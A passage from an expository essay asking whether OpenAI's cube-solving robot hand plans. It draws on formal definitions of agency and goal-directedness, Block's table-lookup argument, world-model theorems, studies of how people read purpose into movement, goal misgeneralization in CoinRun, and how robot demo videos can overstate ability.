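A comparison based on what a system happens to do can also make luck look like purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

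The simplest example is a mouse on ice that can head left or right. It reaches the side it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two probabilities of getting the cheese swap, and heading left becomes the better choice even though the cheese is still usually on the right. If the mouse learns of the change and switches direction, its behaviour depends on where its movements lead. If it keeps heading right, it may only have a habit of going right.

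A good record isn't enough to pass this test, because the experimenter has to intervene. But a system can pass without planning. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn of the change through repeated trials, so a mouse that slowly gave up unrewarded movements would pass without predicting anything. They also mention a stricter account of goal-directed systems, proposed by Richard Ngo in 2020, that lists planning as one of six properties. They describe such systems as agentic in a much stronger sense than their own definition requires.

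By the same test, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because its weights no longer change. This makes more precise the suggestion that the foresight in a trained reaction belongs to the training.

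OpenAI's hand is a borderline case. Its weights are also fixed, but its recurrent memory lets it respond to the effects of its recent commands. If a joint became sluggish and the hand adjusted its movements in response, it would meet at least the wording of the definition, though only for changes it could detect and compensate for within a trial. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of functional agency on this definition, and observes that the AI community generally sets looser conditions for agency than those applied to humans.

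### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

The first step is to model what somebody pursuing the goal would do. Real agents make mistakes, so the model has to cover every degree of skill. For each level of success that the situation permits, MacDermott and colleagues take the behaviour that reaches exactly this level and is otherwise as random as possible. From this family they select the member that best predicts the system. The score for one decision is then the average, over the choices the system makes, of

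ln(probability the model gave to the choice) − ln(1 / number of options)

and the scores for successive decisions add up. Take a mouse that can see whether its cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, so the score is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5), or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. One that moves at random scores 0. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

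MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where a policy has to reach a target while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09. In a second experiment, they enlarged the target from one square to four, and the score of the best policy for that target fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When many policies can reach a target, reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it.

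The score depends heavily on which results the observer measures. Every policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a machine that replays a stored finger movement would get the top score for "wanting" to make that movement. This is the same problem as in the lectern example. For a robot hand, the observer should therefore measure effects on the cube. The target also has to include the instruction, because the hand receives a new subgoal every few seconds and its movements make sense only in relation to that subgoal.

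A theorem in the same paper bears more directly on planning. If an action can affect a distant result only through some intermediate state, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the distant result. In the paper's example, an agent directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow. The hand's present finger movements can affect later subgoals only through the positions of the cube and fingers at the end of the current subgoal, and through whatever the memory retains. So if the hand took later subgoals into account, it should tend to finish the current one in particular grips. But it would show the same preference if training had simply made those grips a habit.

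MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in small simulations and warn that it may be impractical to compute in high-dimensional settings, and controlling a hand with 20 driven joints is a high-dimensional problem. They also accept that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they end up in different situations. Unlike Dennett, they suggest that analysing the algorithm inside a network could eventually identify its goals more reliably than studying its behaviour, although in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

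### Five knocks to a cube

An invented example shows what these methods can and cannot establish. Suppose that while a robot hand is turning a face of a cube, somebody knocks the cube out of place five times, and the hand corrects it each time. On a goal-seeking account, the hand is trying to get the face to its target, and the probability of each correction is 0.9. On a replay account, the hand is carrying out a stored movement that sometimes happens to push the cube back, and the probability is 0.25. If the outcomes are independent under each account, each correction multiplies the odds in favour of goal-seeking by 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6, and five corrections multiply them by 3.6⁵, or about 605. Someone who initially thought replay a hundred times more likely should now consider goal-seeking about six times more likely. With four corrections and one failure, the factor would be only about 22.

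However, both a planner and a feedback controller count as goal-seeking. Each correction has a probability of 0.9 under either one, so observing it leaves the odds between them unchanged. Suppose an observer initially gives the planner, the controller and replay a probability of one third each. After five corrections, the probability of replay falls below 0.1%, and the other two rise to just under 50% each. The corrections make planning more likely only because they make replay less likely, so even five hundred more would not raise the probability of planning above one half.

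A defender of the behavioural view can accept this result and argue that the test was badly chosen. The five knocks repeat one kind of situation, in which a planner and a controller do the same thing. If the two behaved alike in every possible situation, on this view either both would plan or neither would. If they differ in some situations, the observer should test them in those. Suppose, in the invented example, that the quickest correction sometimes leaves the cube in a grip that makes the next turn difficult, and that in those cases the planner chooses a slower, safer correction with probability 0.8 and the controller with probability 0.4. Each slower correction doubles the odds in favour of planning, so ten in a row raise even odds to 1,024 to 1.

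Even this would rule out only a controller that takes no account of grips. A network whose training had discouraged awkward grips might also choose the slower correction 80% of the time, without predicting anything. A behaviourist would respond by widening the range of tests again, with cubes of unfamiliar weight, fingers that no longer bend fully and new combinations of turns. An account that explains the behaviour as separate reactions must add more of them for every new kind of situation, so at some point it becomes longer than a description of the system as a planner. Planning would then be a real pattern by Dennett's standard. Critics object that a large enough table of reactions could behave like a planner in every situation without planning. However, a theorem about world models (internal means of predicting the effects of actions) suggests that sufficiently flexible behaviour cannot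 come from reactions alone.

An observer has less room to widen the range of cases with OpenAI's hand, because the policy never receives the next subgoal in advance. Even a perfect planner could therefore only favour grips that are useful in general, and a well-trained habit would produce the same grips.

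## The view that planning is a process inside the system

According to a third view, planning happens inside a system before it acts. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every possible situation, including using the same grips on the cube, even though one plans and the other acts from well-trained habit.

The best-known argument for a view of this kind is about intelligence in general. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

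### A machine with every answer in store

Block argued against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. He first fixed the idea's obvious weakness, which is that judges are gullible. A two-hundred-line program had imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore replaced the judge with a stricter standard, the ability to answer sensibly whatever the other party types.

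Block then described a machine that would meet this standard. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When somebody types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the person's next remark, it picks again from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would never give a foolish answer, yet he concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers would already have thought of any clever pun it made.

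In reply to the objection that every machine owes its abilities to its makers, Block said that a machine with general methods for learning or solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as children do although their parents brought them up. He also argued that a machine that only looks up its responses in a list would be unintelligent even if the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident. By Block's standard, whether a trained network, whose responses nobody wrote, is planning depends on the processing in the finished policy, not on the search that took place during training.

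Psychologism does not require a system to work as people do. Block imagined Martians who share human culture but process information quite differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He ruled out one kind of processing and admitted he could not say much about the "richness" that real intelligence needs. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Behaviour is easier to judge with a Rubik's Cube, since nobody disputes whether a cube is solved.

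### The cube table

One hypothetical program solves a cube by searching for a shortest solution, making the first turn, and then searching again from the new arrangement. A second program looks up each turn in a table, like the machine for the 2×2×2 cube. For each of the full cube's roughly 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, the table lists the turn that the searching program would make. At 5 bits an entry, it takes up about 27 exabytes, or 27 billion gigabytes. Both programs make the same turns from any scramble, even if somebody twists a face halfway through. Only the searching program plans, because only it considers possible future actions.

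The usual reply is that such tables are too large to matter. Block estimated that there are around 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The cube table doesn't need this defence, because it could be built. It would be extremely expensive, but enough storage exists, and a thousand computers that each filled in a billion entries a second would finish in about 16 months.

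The reply is stronger against the idea that a real network works like a table. At four bytes each, the 14 million weights of OpenAI's policy take up about 56 megabytes, while the cube table would be roughly 480 billion times larger. A table for the policy's own task would be larger still. The positions of the fingertips and the cube, the cube's orientation and its face angles take at least 27 numbers to describe. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10^27 situations, before counting the target or the memory, which is too many for the network to store a separate response for each.

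General rules for reacting need far less space. A rule such as "push harder the further the face is from its target" covers every angle with a single number. Even the puzzle can be solved without search. Beginners' methods fit on a few pages and list which memorised sequence to use for each pattern, though they take many extra turns. A small network could contain rules like these without planning.

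Block reports that Dennett wanted to amend the behavioural definition to exclude the conversation machine. Under this amendment, a system would be intelligent only if it answered sensibly and the resources it needed did not grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on how the system produces its answers. He added that the amendment might exclude people too, if human thinking only postpones the exponential growth.

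The difference between a planner and a table can be very small, however. Suppose the table lists each arrangement's distance from the solved state in quarter turns, instead of the best turn. No distance exceeds 26, so 5 bits are again enough. The program works out which arrangement each of the twelve possible quarter turns would produce, looks up their distances, and makes the turn that leads to the lowest. A table of best quarter turns would produce the same behaviour if both settled ties the same way. But the program that uses distances compares the predicted consequences of possible actions, so it plans, though only one turn ahead. Kociemba's program does more planning, with smaller tables and a longer search.

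A critic may reasonably ask why such a small difference deserves a different word. One answer is that the difference could matter if a face jammed. The program with the distances could immediately pick the best remaining turn, though its distances would no longer be exact, while the other program would have only a turn that the hand couldn't make. A behaviourist would point out that this is a difference in behaviour, and Block could respond by adding entries for jammed faces to the table.

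### Three conditions and an internal search

Block's argument explains why a table does not think, but not what planning is. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) offer a definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They needed it to study a network that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a built-in world model. Earlier definitions assumed such a model, because researchers usually had in mind programs like MuZero, which searches possible futures in a model of its environment. Bush and colleagues also set aside planning that takes place only during training, and ask what happens when the system chooses an action.

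On this view, a plan is a sequence of potential future actions. A system plans if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The cube table does not meet the first condition because it never forms a sequence. A machine that replays a stored movement has a sequence but does not evaluate it. A network that computes a good plan but acts for unrelated reasons does not meet the third condition.

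Bush and colleagues look for different evidence for each condition: internal activity that corresponds to future actions or their effects, signs that the system avoids or improves bad plans, and changes in behaviour when they alter the plan from outside. For the robot hand, the plan would have to be a series of future finger movements or the resulting cube positions, not the list of face turns, which the solver supplies. A single pass through the network leaves little room for a long search, but the policy's recurrent memory could carry an unfinished plan from one command to the next.

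*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), a paper on AI safety, gives a stricter definition. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective, and explicitly represents that objective. Planning algorithms qualify, and so do the learning algorithms that search for good network weights. A bottle cap holds water in very well but does not qualify, because its designer did the searching. The cube table resembles the bottle cap, since all the search took place while somebody was filling it in.

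A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. A program that searches for the line that best fits some data is an optimizer, but it considers no future actions. A network could also form, check and revise plans without containing anything that an engineer could identify as an explicit objective, which would meet Bush and colleagues' definition but not Hubinger and colleagues'. OpenAI's policy receives a target, but this doesn't show that it searches, because a thermostat also receives a target and does not search. Nor do the probabilities that the policy assigns to the possible position changes for a joint show that it is scoring its options. Each probability is only how likely the policy is to choose that change, and the network could produce it without predicting any results.

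### A theorem about flexible agents

If planning involves predicting consequences, we might look for it in an internal model of how the world responds to actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that sufficiently flexible agents do need one.

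The term "world model" now has many uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among them. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as an estimate, for every state and every action, of the probability of each possible next state, which excludes a mere record of the present state.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must stay the same over time, and some series of actions must lead from any state to any other. The agent must observe the state fully, and its choices must not be random. It receives goals made up of subgoals in a fixed order, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal may also offer a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals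 in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times a perfect agent's. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 is at least half as likely to succeed as a perfect agent.

Given such an agent, an experimenter can use its choices alone to estimate the probability *p* that a particular action has a particular result. The error is at most

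√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is about 0.07 for an action that works half the time and a perfect agent that can handle 101 subgoals. It rises to 0.1 if the agent does only half as well as possible, and falls to 0.01 if that agent can handle 10,001 subgoals. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned accurate information about its environment if it does reasonably well at very long tasks.

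The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push turns a face with probability 0.7, and the agent can always return to the starting position for another try. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can begin with action A and then have the push succeed at most *k* times in ten tries, or begin with action B and then have the push succeed more than *k* times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it is betting on.

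The experimenter raises *k* step by step. The chance of at most six successes is about 35%, and the chance of at most seven is about 62%, so a perfect agent bets on more than *k* successes up to *k* = 6 and switches at *k* = 7. The estimate is the switching point minus one half, divided by the number of tries, which gives 0.65. With a hundred tries, the agent would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8 in ten tries, so the estimate from its bets is less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the complete model without the agent having to carry out any of the tasks.

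Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error was 0.171 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience, with goals of depth 10, and fell to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depth 600. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. All the agents planned with an explicit learned world model, although the method had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore confirms that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it does not test whether a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

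### One subgoal at a time

The bound does not cover agents that can handle only one subgoal, because at *n* = 1 it involves division by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore examined agents whose goals must be met immediately after the first action, and proved that even perfect choices by such an agent reveal no probabilities. If two pushes are equally likely to turn a face, choosing either is perfect, whether both work 1% of the time or 99%. An agent with only immediate goals needs to know at most which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

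OpenAI's policy seems to fall between the two results. It receives its subgoals one at a time, but they are not immediate, because each takes many commands to reach. Although the hand can complete dozens of subgoals in a row, the policy never receives them as a single goal, and it has no input through which an experimenter could offer it the bets. The complete robot does pursue a long series of subgoals, but its solver already contains an exact model of what each face turn does.

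The theorem also leaves out much of what makes the hand's task hard. Its "eventually" goals have no deadline, and under its assumptions an agent can reach any state with certainty by repeatedly choosing actions that might bring it closer. To do this, the agent needs information about which outcomes are possible, but not how probable they are. The real hand has limited time, and if it drops the cube, no finger movement will bring it back. A policy has to account for these risks and may well learn something about probabilities in the process, but that is a plausible guess that doesn't follow from the proof. The policy also doesn't observe everything that matters, such as the cube's friction. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and somewhat less general agents, but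 its proof still relies on goals with a sequence of subgoals.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that an agent plans. A table that listed the right action for every state, history and compound goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could work out the probabilities from its entries. By this definition the table contains a world model, yet it produces actions without predicting or comparing anything. Sufficiently flexible behaviour thus requires information about the world, but the theorem does not rule out that a huge set of stored reactions holds it. Richens and colleagues themselves say the proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

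Planning doesn't require an accurate model either. A chess beginner who thinks three moves ahead but misjudges every exchange is still planning, though badly. She may lose so often that the theorem implies nothing about what she knows.

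## What a demonstration lets an observer conclude

OpenAI's video shows neither the network nor the solver, so anyone judging the robot hand from it had to infer the machine's goals from its movements. People make such inferences within seconds and often agree on them. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what these inferences depend on, and their experiments help separate what viewers can reasonably conclude from what they add themselves.

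### How people see purpose in movement

Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. In the first experiment, according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, the students only had to write down what happened. Of the 34 students, one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, who fought and chased one another. In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 other students to treat the shapes as people, and their answers were very similar. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a page made for a psychology class, reports that 97% described the large triangle as aggressive and 75% described the disc as frightened or timid.

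Heider and Simmel filmed cardboard shapes on a glass plate, and nearly everyone in the second experiment agreed about the temper of one of the shapes. The psychologists wanted to know which features of the motion produced this response, and wrote that their aim was not "to determine the correctness of the response". The students did get something right, because the people who moved the shapes had devised a plot. Viewers of OpenAI's video who sensed that something had worked out the puzzle were also right, but the solver had done that rather than the hand.

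Infants seem to expect purposeful movement to be efficient. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants lost interest, the barrier was removed, and the small circle either made the familiar jump or took a new, straight path to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign that it surprised them. Other infants had first watched the circle jump needlessly, with the barrier out of its way, and they did not look longer at the jump afterwards.

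Csibra and Gergely (1998) argued in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants in the first group did not need to credit the circle with a desire to reach its partner or a belief about the barrier. An infant can make sense of the jump by relating the action, the obstacle that is there now and the state that the action leads to. None of these has to be in the circle's mind. Adults who say that a robot hand "wants" to turn a face may be describing only these three things, and such a description would fit a thermostat as well as a planner.

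Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this kind of inference into a calculation in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Their observer works out how an efficient agent would act for each goal it might have, and then asks which goal makes the observed actions most probable. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

where the last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The model assumes that agents usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes, so the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × value). The value measures how well the action serves the goal, including the cost of the route that remains. With β at zero the agent moves at random, and with a very high β it always takes the best action.

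To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed people an agent moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, stopped the animation at various points and asked how likely each destination was. The best version of the model allowed the agent to change its goal on the way, and its predictions correlated with the average ratings at more than 0.9. The formula therefore approximates how people judge goals. But the planning in "inverse planning" takes place in the observer, as with the formal measures of agency.

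People explain a robot's behaviour much as they explain a person's. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 participants pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot. Participants rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. Their ratings were largely similar for the robot and the person, but differed somewhat on how well goals and character traits explained the behaviour.

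Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed about a hundred participants short picture stories about iCub, a child-sized robot, and asked them to move a slider between a mechanical explanation (0) and a mental one (100). The average was about 41, slightly towards the mechanical side. Together, the two studies suggest that people readily use the language of intentions for robots but do not insist on it when offered a mechanical explanation. A viewer's remark that the hand is "figuring it out" is therefore weak evidence of what the viewer believes, and even weaker evidence of what the network does.

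### Turning the wrong face

The hand seems most thoughtful when something goes wrong. Akkaya and colleagues observed that it sometimes turned the wrong face by accident. Their best policies usually turned that face back and then resumed the original subgoal without a new instruction. When the hand got stuck on a difficult turn, it often changed its grip after a while and tried a different way. The team described these recoveries with words like "usually" and "often" and did not count them.

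When a robot hand turns a side face, turns it back and then turns the top face, it looks to a viewer like somebody noticing a mistake. Inverse planning, which infers an agent's goal from its actions, explains part of that impression. Suppose a viewer at first considers two goals equally likely, turning the top face and turning a side face. Suppose also that every action helps one goal and hinders the other, with a difference in value of 1, and that β, which sets how reliably the agent chooses the better action, is 2. The agent then takes the helpful action with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. When the side face turns, the odds become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the side face as the goal. They return to even when the hand turns it back, then become 7.4 to 1 in favour of the top face when the top face turns. The viewer concludes that the hand was trying to turn the top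 face all along and that the first turn was an accident.

This conclusion about the goal is correct, but the calculation doesn't support the further claim that the hand noticed its mistake. If the hand accidentally gives a side face a quarter turn, that face's sensed angle is 90 degrees from its target, and turning the face back closes the gap. A policy that had only learned to reduce such gaps, as its reward encouraged, would turn the face back and carry on. It wouldn't need to record that it had caused the error or predict what would happen if the error remained. It would presumably do the same if a person had turned the face before the trial began.

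The order of the corrections looks like better evidence of understanding, but it also has a possible mechanical explanation. When the hand turned a side face by mistake, it usually turned that face back before turning the top face as instructed. Solving the puzzle requires this order, because turning the top face first would leave several pieces in the wrong places even once all six faces were at their target angles. However, the policy receives only the angles, which would be the same at the end in either order. A partly turned side face also blocks the faces at right angles to it, which is a mechanical reason to straighten it first. A full quarter turn doesn't block them, so those cases would be more informative, but the team did not report them separately.

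### Success that hides the goal

Inverse planning can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same actions, however many successes an observer watches. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how badly this can mislead people about a trained system. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. The trained agent reliably reached it in new levels of the same kind, and an observer would have said it had learned to get the coin.

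The team then put the coin in other places. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. It had learned to go to the end, or just to keep moving right, but nobody could have seen this in the original levels because the coin was always at the end. When the team moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

Later work found ways to reduce the problem. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) reported a method that gets the agent to collect the displaced coin without new information about rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing training levels. The usual way is to draw them at random and maximize the average score, which can leave the wrong goal in place if levels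 that separate the two goals are rare. The alternative is to concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent close to the ideal solution under this second approach cannot have learned the wrong goal in this sense. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of the second kind were more robust but did not always find that solution. Domain randomization, the family of methods that includes OpenAI's training, produced agents with the wrong goal.

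In OpenAI's video, solving the cube and completing the current subgoal always go together, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. They were separate only in the trials where the hand scrambled a solved cube. An observer also can't tell from most footage whether a finger movement suits only the current turn or prepares for the next.

### What footage can leave out

Even a careful viewer can reason only from what is on the screen. The most obvious omission is failed takes. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each take, the chance of at least one success in *k* takes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes. One that succeeds only 5% of the time has a better than even chance of at least one in fourteen.

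Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, give several examples of the gap between what a clip shows and how often a robot succeeds. The company Physical Intelligence filmed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but its average success rate over a set of similarly difficult tasks was about 52%. The robot company Figure provided better evidence by releasing an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages, which included many attempts and the failures among them. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and viewers could see that the robot was roughly four times slower than an average worker.

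Remote operation is harder to detect, because a person can make all the decisions while the robot carries out the movements. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers spotted a human operator's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. To a viewer who missed the operator's hand, the folding would have been good evidence of planning, but the operator did that planning.

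Playback speed matters because hesitation and repeated attempts are easier to overlook in a fast video. In a video from the company Skild AI, a robot put earphones into their case. Rivière and Denain found its speed difficult to judge because the playback speed varied, but they estimated that it was at least three times slower than a person.

Special sensors can also be invisible to a viewer. OpenAI's hand completed about twice as many subgoals with a cube that measured its own face angles as with an ordinary one, but a viewer would have difficulty telling from a few seconds of film which cube had the sensors.

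Starting conditions can make a task easier than it looks. In the demonstrations with the key, the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain inferred that its makers had trained it on those particular locks. They also describe a robot at Berkeley that helps assemble an IKEA shelf. It handles only one type of plank, the last plank has purpose-built handles, and a person drives all the screws.

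Finally, footage rarely shows which decisions come from external software. Marcus complained about this omission in 2019, and it recurred in the 2026 announcement of another cube-solving robot.

### Genesis AI's hands

In May 2026 Genesis AI, a robotics company based in Paris and California, released videos of a two-handed robot cooking, handling laboratory equipment and solving a Rubik's Cube. Genesis AI's technical post, *GENE-26.5* (2026), states that an external solver generates the commands for the cube while the robot works. The system translates these commands into language instructions, which a trained model carries out. The post cites OpenAI's work as the precedent for this arrangement. Genesis AI's press release, *GENE 26.5* (2026), says that solving the cube requires "coordinated, high-speed reasoning" but does not mention the solver. The Robot Report, a trade publication, repeated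 the press release's wording.

The two companies disclosed different things about their cube-solving robots.

| | OpenAI's hand (2019) | Genesis AI's hands (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face turns | Kociemba's solver | External solver |
| Success rate for the cube | Results of all ten trials for each policy | None in the announcement |
| Remote operation | None | None; labelled "Autonomous" |
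| Speed | Average time for each flip and rotation | Video labelled as normal speed |
| Sensing of the cube's faces | Sensors in the cube, or cameras alone | Not specified in the announcement |
| Starting position | Random scramble in the video, solved cube in the trials | Not specified in the announcement |

Genesis AI's solver works in a closed loop, meaning its commands depend on what has happened to the cube so far. If these hands turned a wrong face and then turned it back, the solver might have commanded the correction. With OpenAI's hand, the correction must have come from the policy, because the subgoal did not change. Two videos could therefore show the same recovery even though different parts of the two systems produced it.

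The hands' cooking shows how easily viewers can draw the wrong conclusion. In TechRadar's *Cette main robotique qui s'essuie les doigts après avoir touché un œuf* (2026), a reporter describes the robot wiping egg yolk off its fingers so naturally that he briefly forgot he was watching robotic hands. According to the article, the company collects its training data from trainers who wear sensor-covered gloves and perform a task, such as cooking an egg, hundreds of times. People wipe their fingers because they are sticky, but the model may do it because the people in its training data did so at the same point in the recipe. The experiment with the jumping circle suggests testing this by keeping the robot's fingers clean and seeing whether it still wipes them.

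The press release and the technical post also differ in smaller ways. The press release lists piano playing among the new model's abilities, but according to the post, a separate policy, trained in simulation, played the piano. The press release introduces the model together with the company's own human-sized hand, and TechRadar reported that hands designed entirely by Genesis AI had performed the tasks. But in the post, Genesis AI calls this hand the "next step" after the model's current hardware, which suggests that the videos show a different type of hand.

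According to Notebookcheck, the company told Business Insider that many steps succeed 90 to 95% of the time, but that the hardest, such as cracking an egg with one hand or moving sliced tomatoes with a knife, succeed only 50 to 60% of the time. These rates multiply over a long task. If a meal has twenty steps, two of them hard, and any failure ends the attempt, the robot would finish about 4 to 14% of its meals. A robot that can repeat a failed step would do better. In either case, an observer can't tell from a video of one complete meal how often the robot succeeds.

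### How much ten trials can show

OpenAI's results are more informative than a video because the team decided in advance to run ten trials and published all of them. But ten is a small number. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a confidence interval, a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a success rate *p* in *n* trials, the 95% Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when *n* is small, is

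( *p* + z²/2*n* ± z √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/*n* ), with z = 1.96

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least half the sequence, 6 of 10 trials | 60% | about 31% to 83% |
| The full sequence, 2 of 10 trials | 20% | about 6% to 51% |

The "60%" in OpenAI's announcement is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from one in three to five in six. For the full sequence, the true rate could be anywhere from one in eighteen to one in two. The team would have needed roughly 90 trials to narrow the first range to about ten percentage points on either side.

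For a single successful run, the same formula gives a range from 21% to 100%, assuming nobody selected the run from several. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and equally difficult. All ten trials used the same scramble, so the intervals don't account for variation between scrambles.

### Performance and competence

Success rates measure how often a robot manages a particular task, but viewers tend to draw broader conclusions. Rodney Brooks explains why in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He distinguishes performance, which is what a system did on one occasion, from competence, the general ability behind it. People can usually infer someone's competence from their performance. For example, someone who correctly describes a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park can be expected to know the shape of a frisbee and roughly how far a person can throw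 one. People mistakenly make the same inference about machines, but a program that produces the same description may have none of this knowledge.

An observer cannot infer from the robot hand's performance the other abilities they would expect in a person. Somebody who solves a Rubik's Cube with one hand can probably open a jar, explain what went wrong after a bad turn and make some progress with a cube of a different size. The policy controlling OpenAI's hand can only flip and rotate one kind of object. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, made a similar criticism in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* (2019). He called OpenAI's results "isolated tasks", each of which had needed extensive engineering. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI disagreed, arguing that few rigid objects would be much more complicated than a Rubik's Cube.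 The demonstration could not settle the disagreement because it included only one such object.

Current guidance on evaluating robots is meant to prevent this kind of overreach. Rivière and Denain assess each task by reliability, speed, cost and transfer (the ability to cope with new objects and places), and they advise against assuming transfer that hasn't been explicitly tested. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers define success before the trials, describe the starting conditions, report how the robot failed and analyse the results statistically. By these standards, OpenAI's paper does fairly well on starting conditions and on publishing every trial, but less well on the disturbances with a glove and a toy giraffe, which it describes without numbers.

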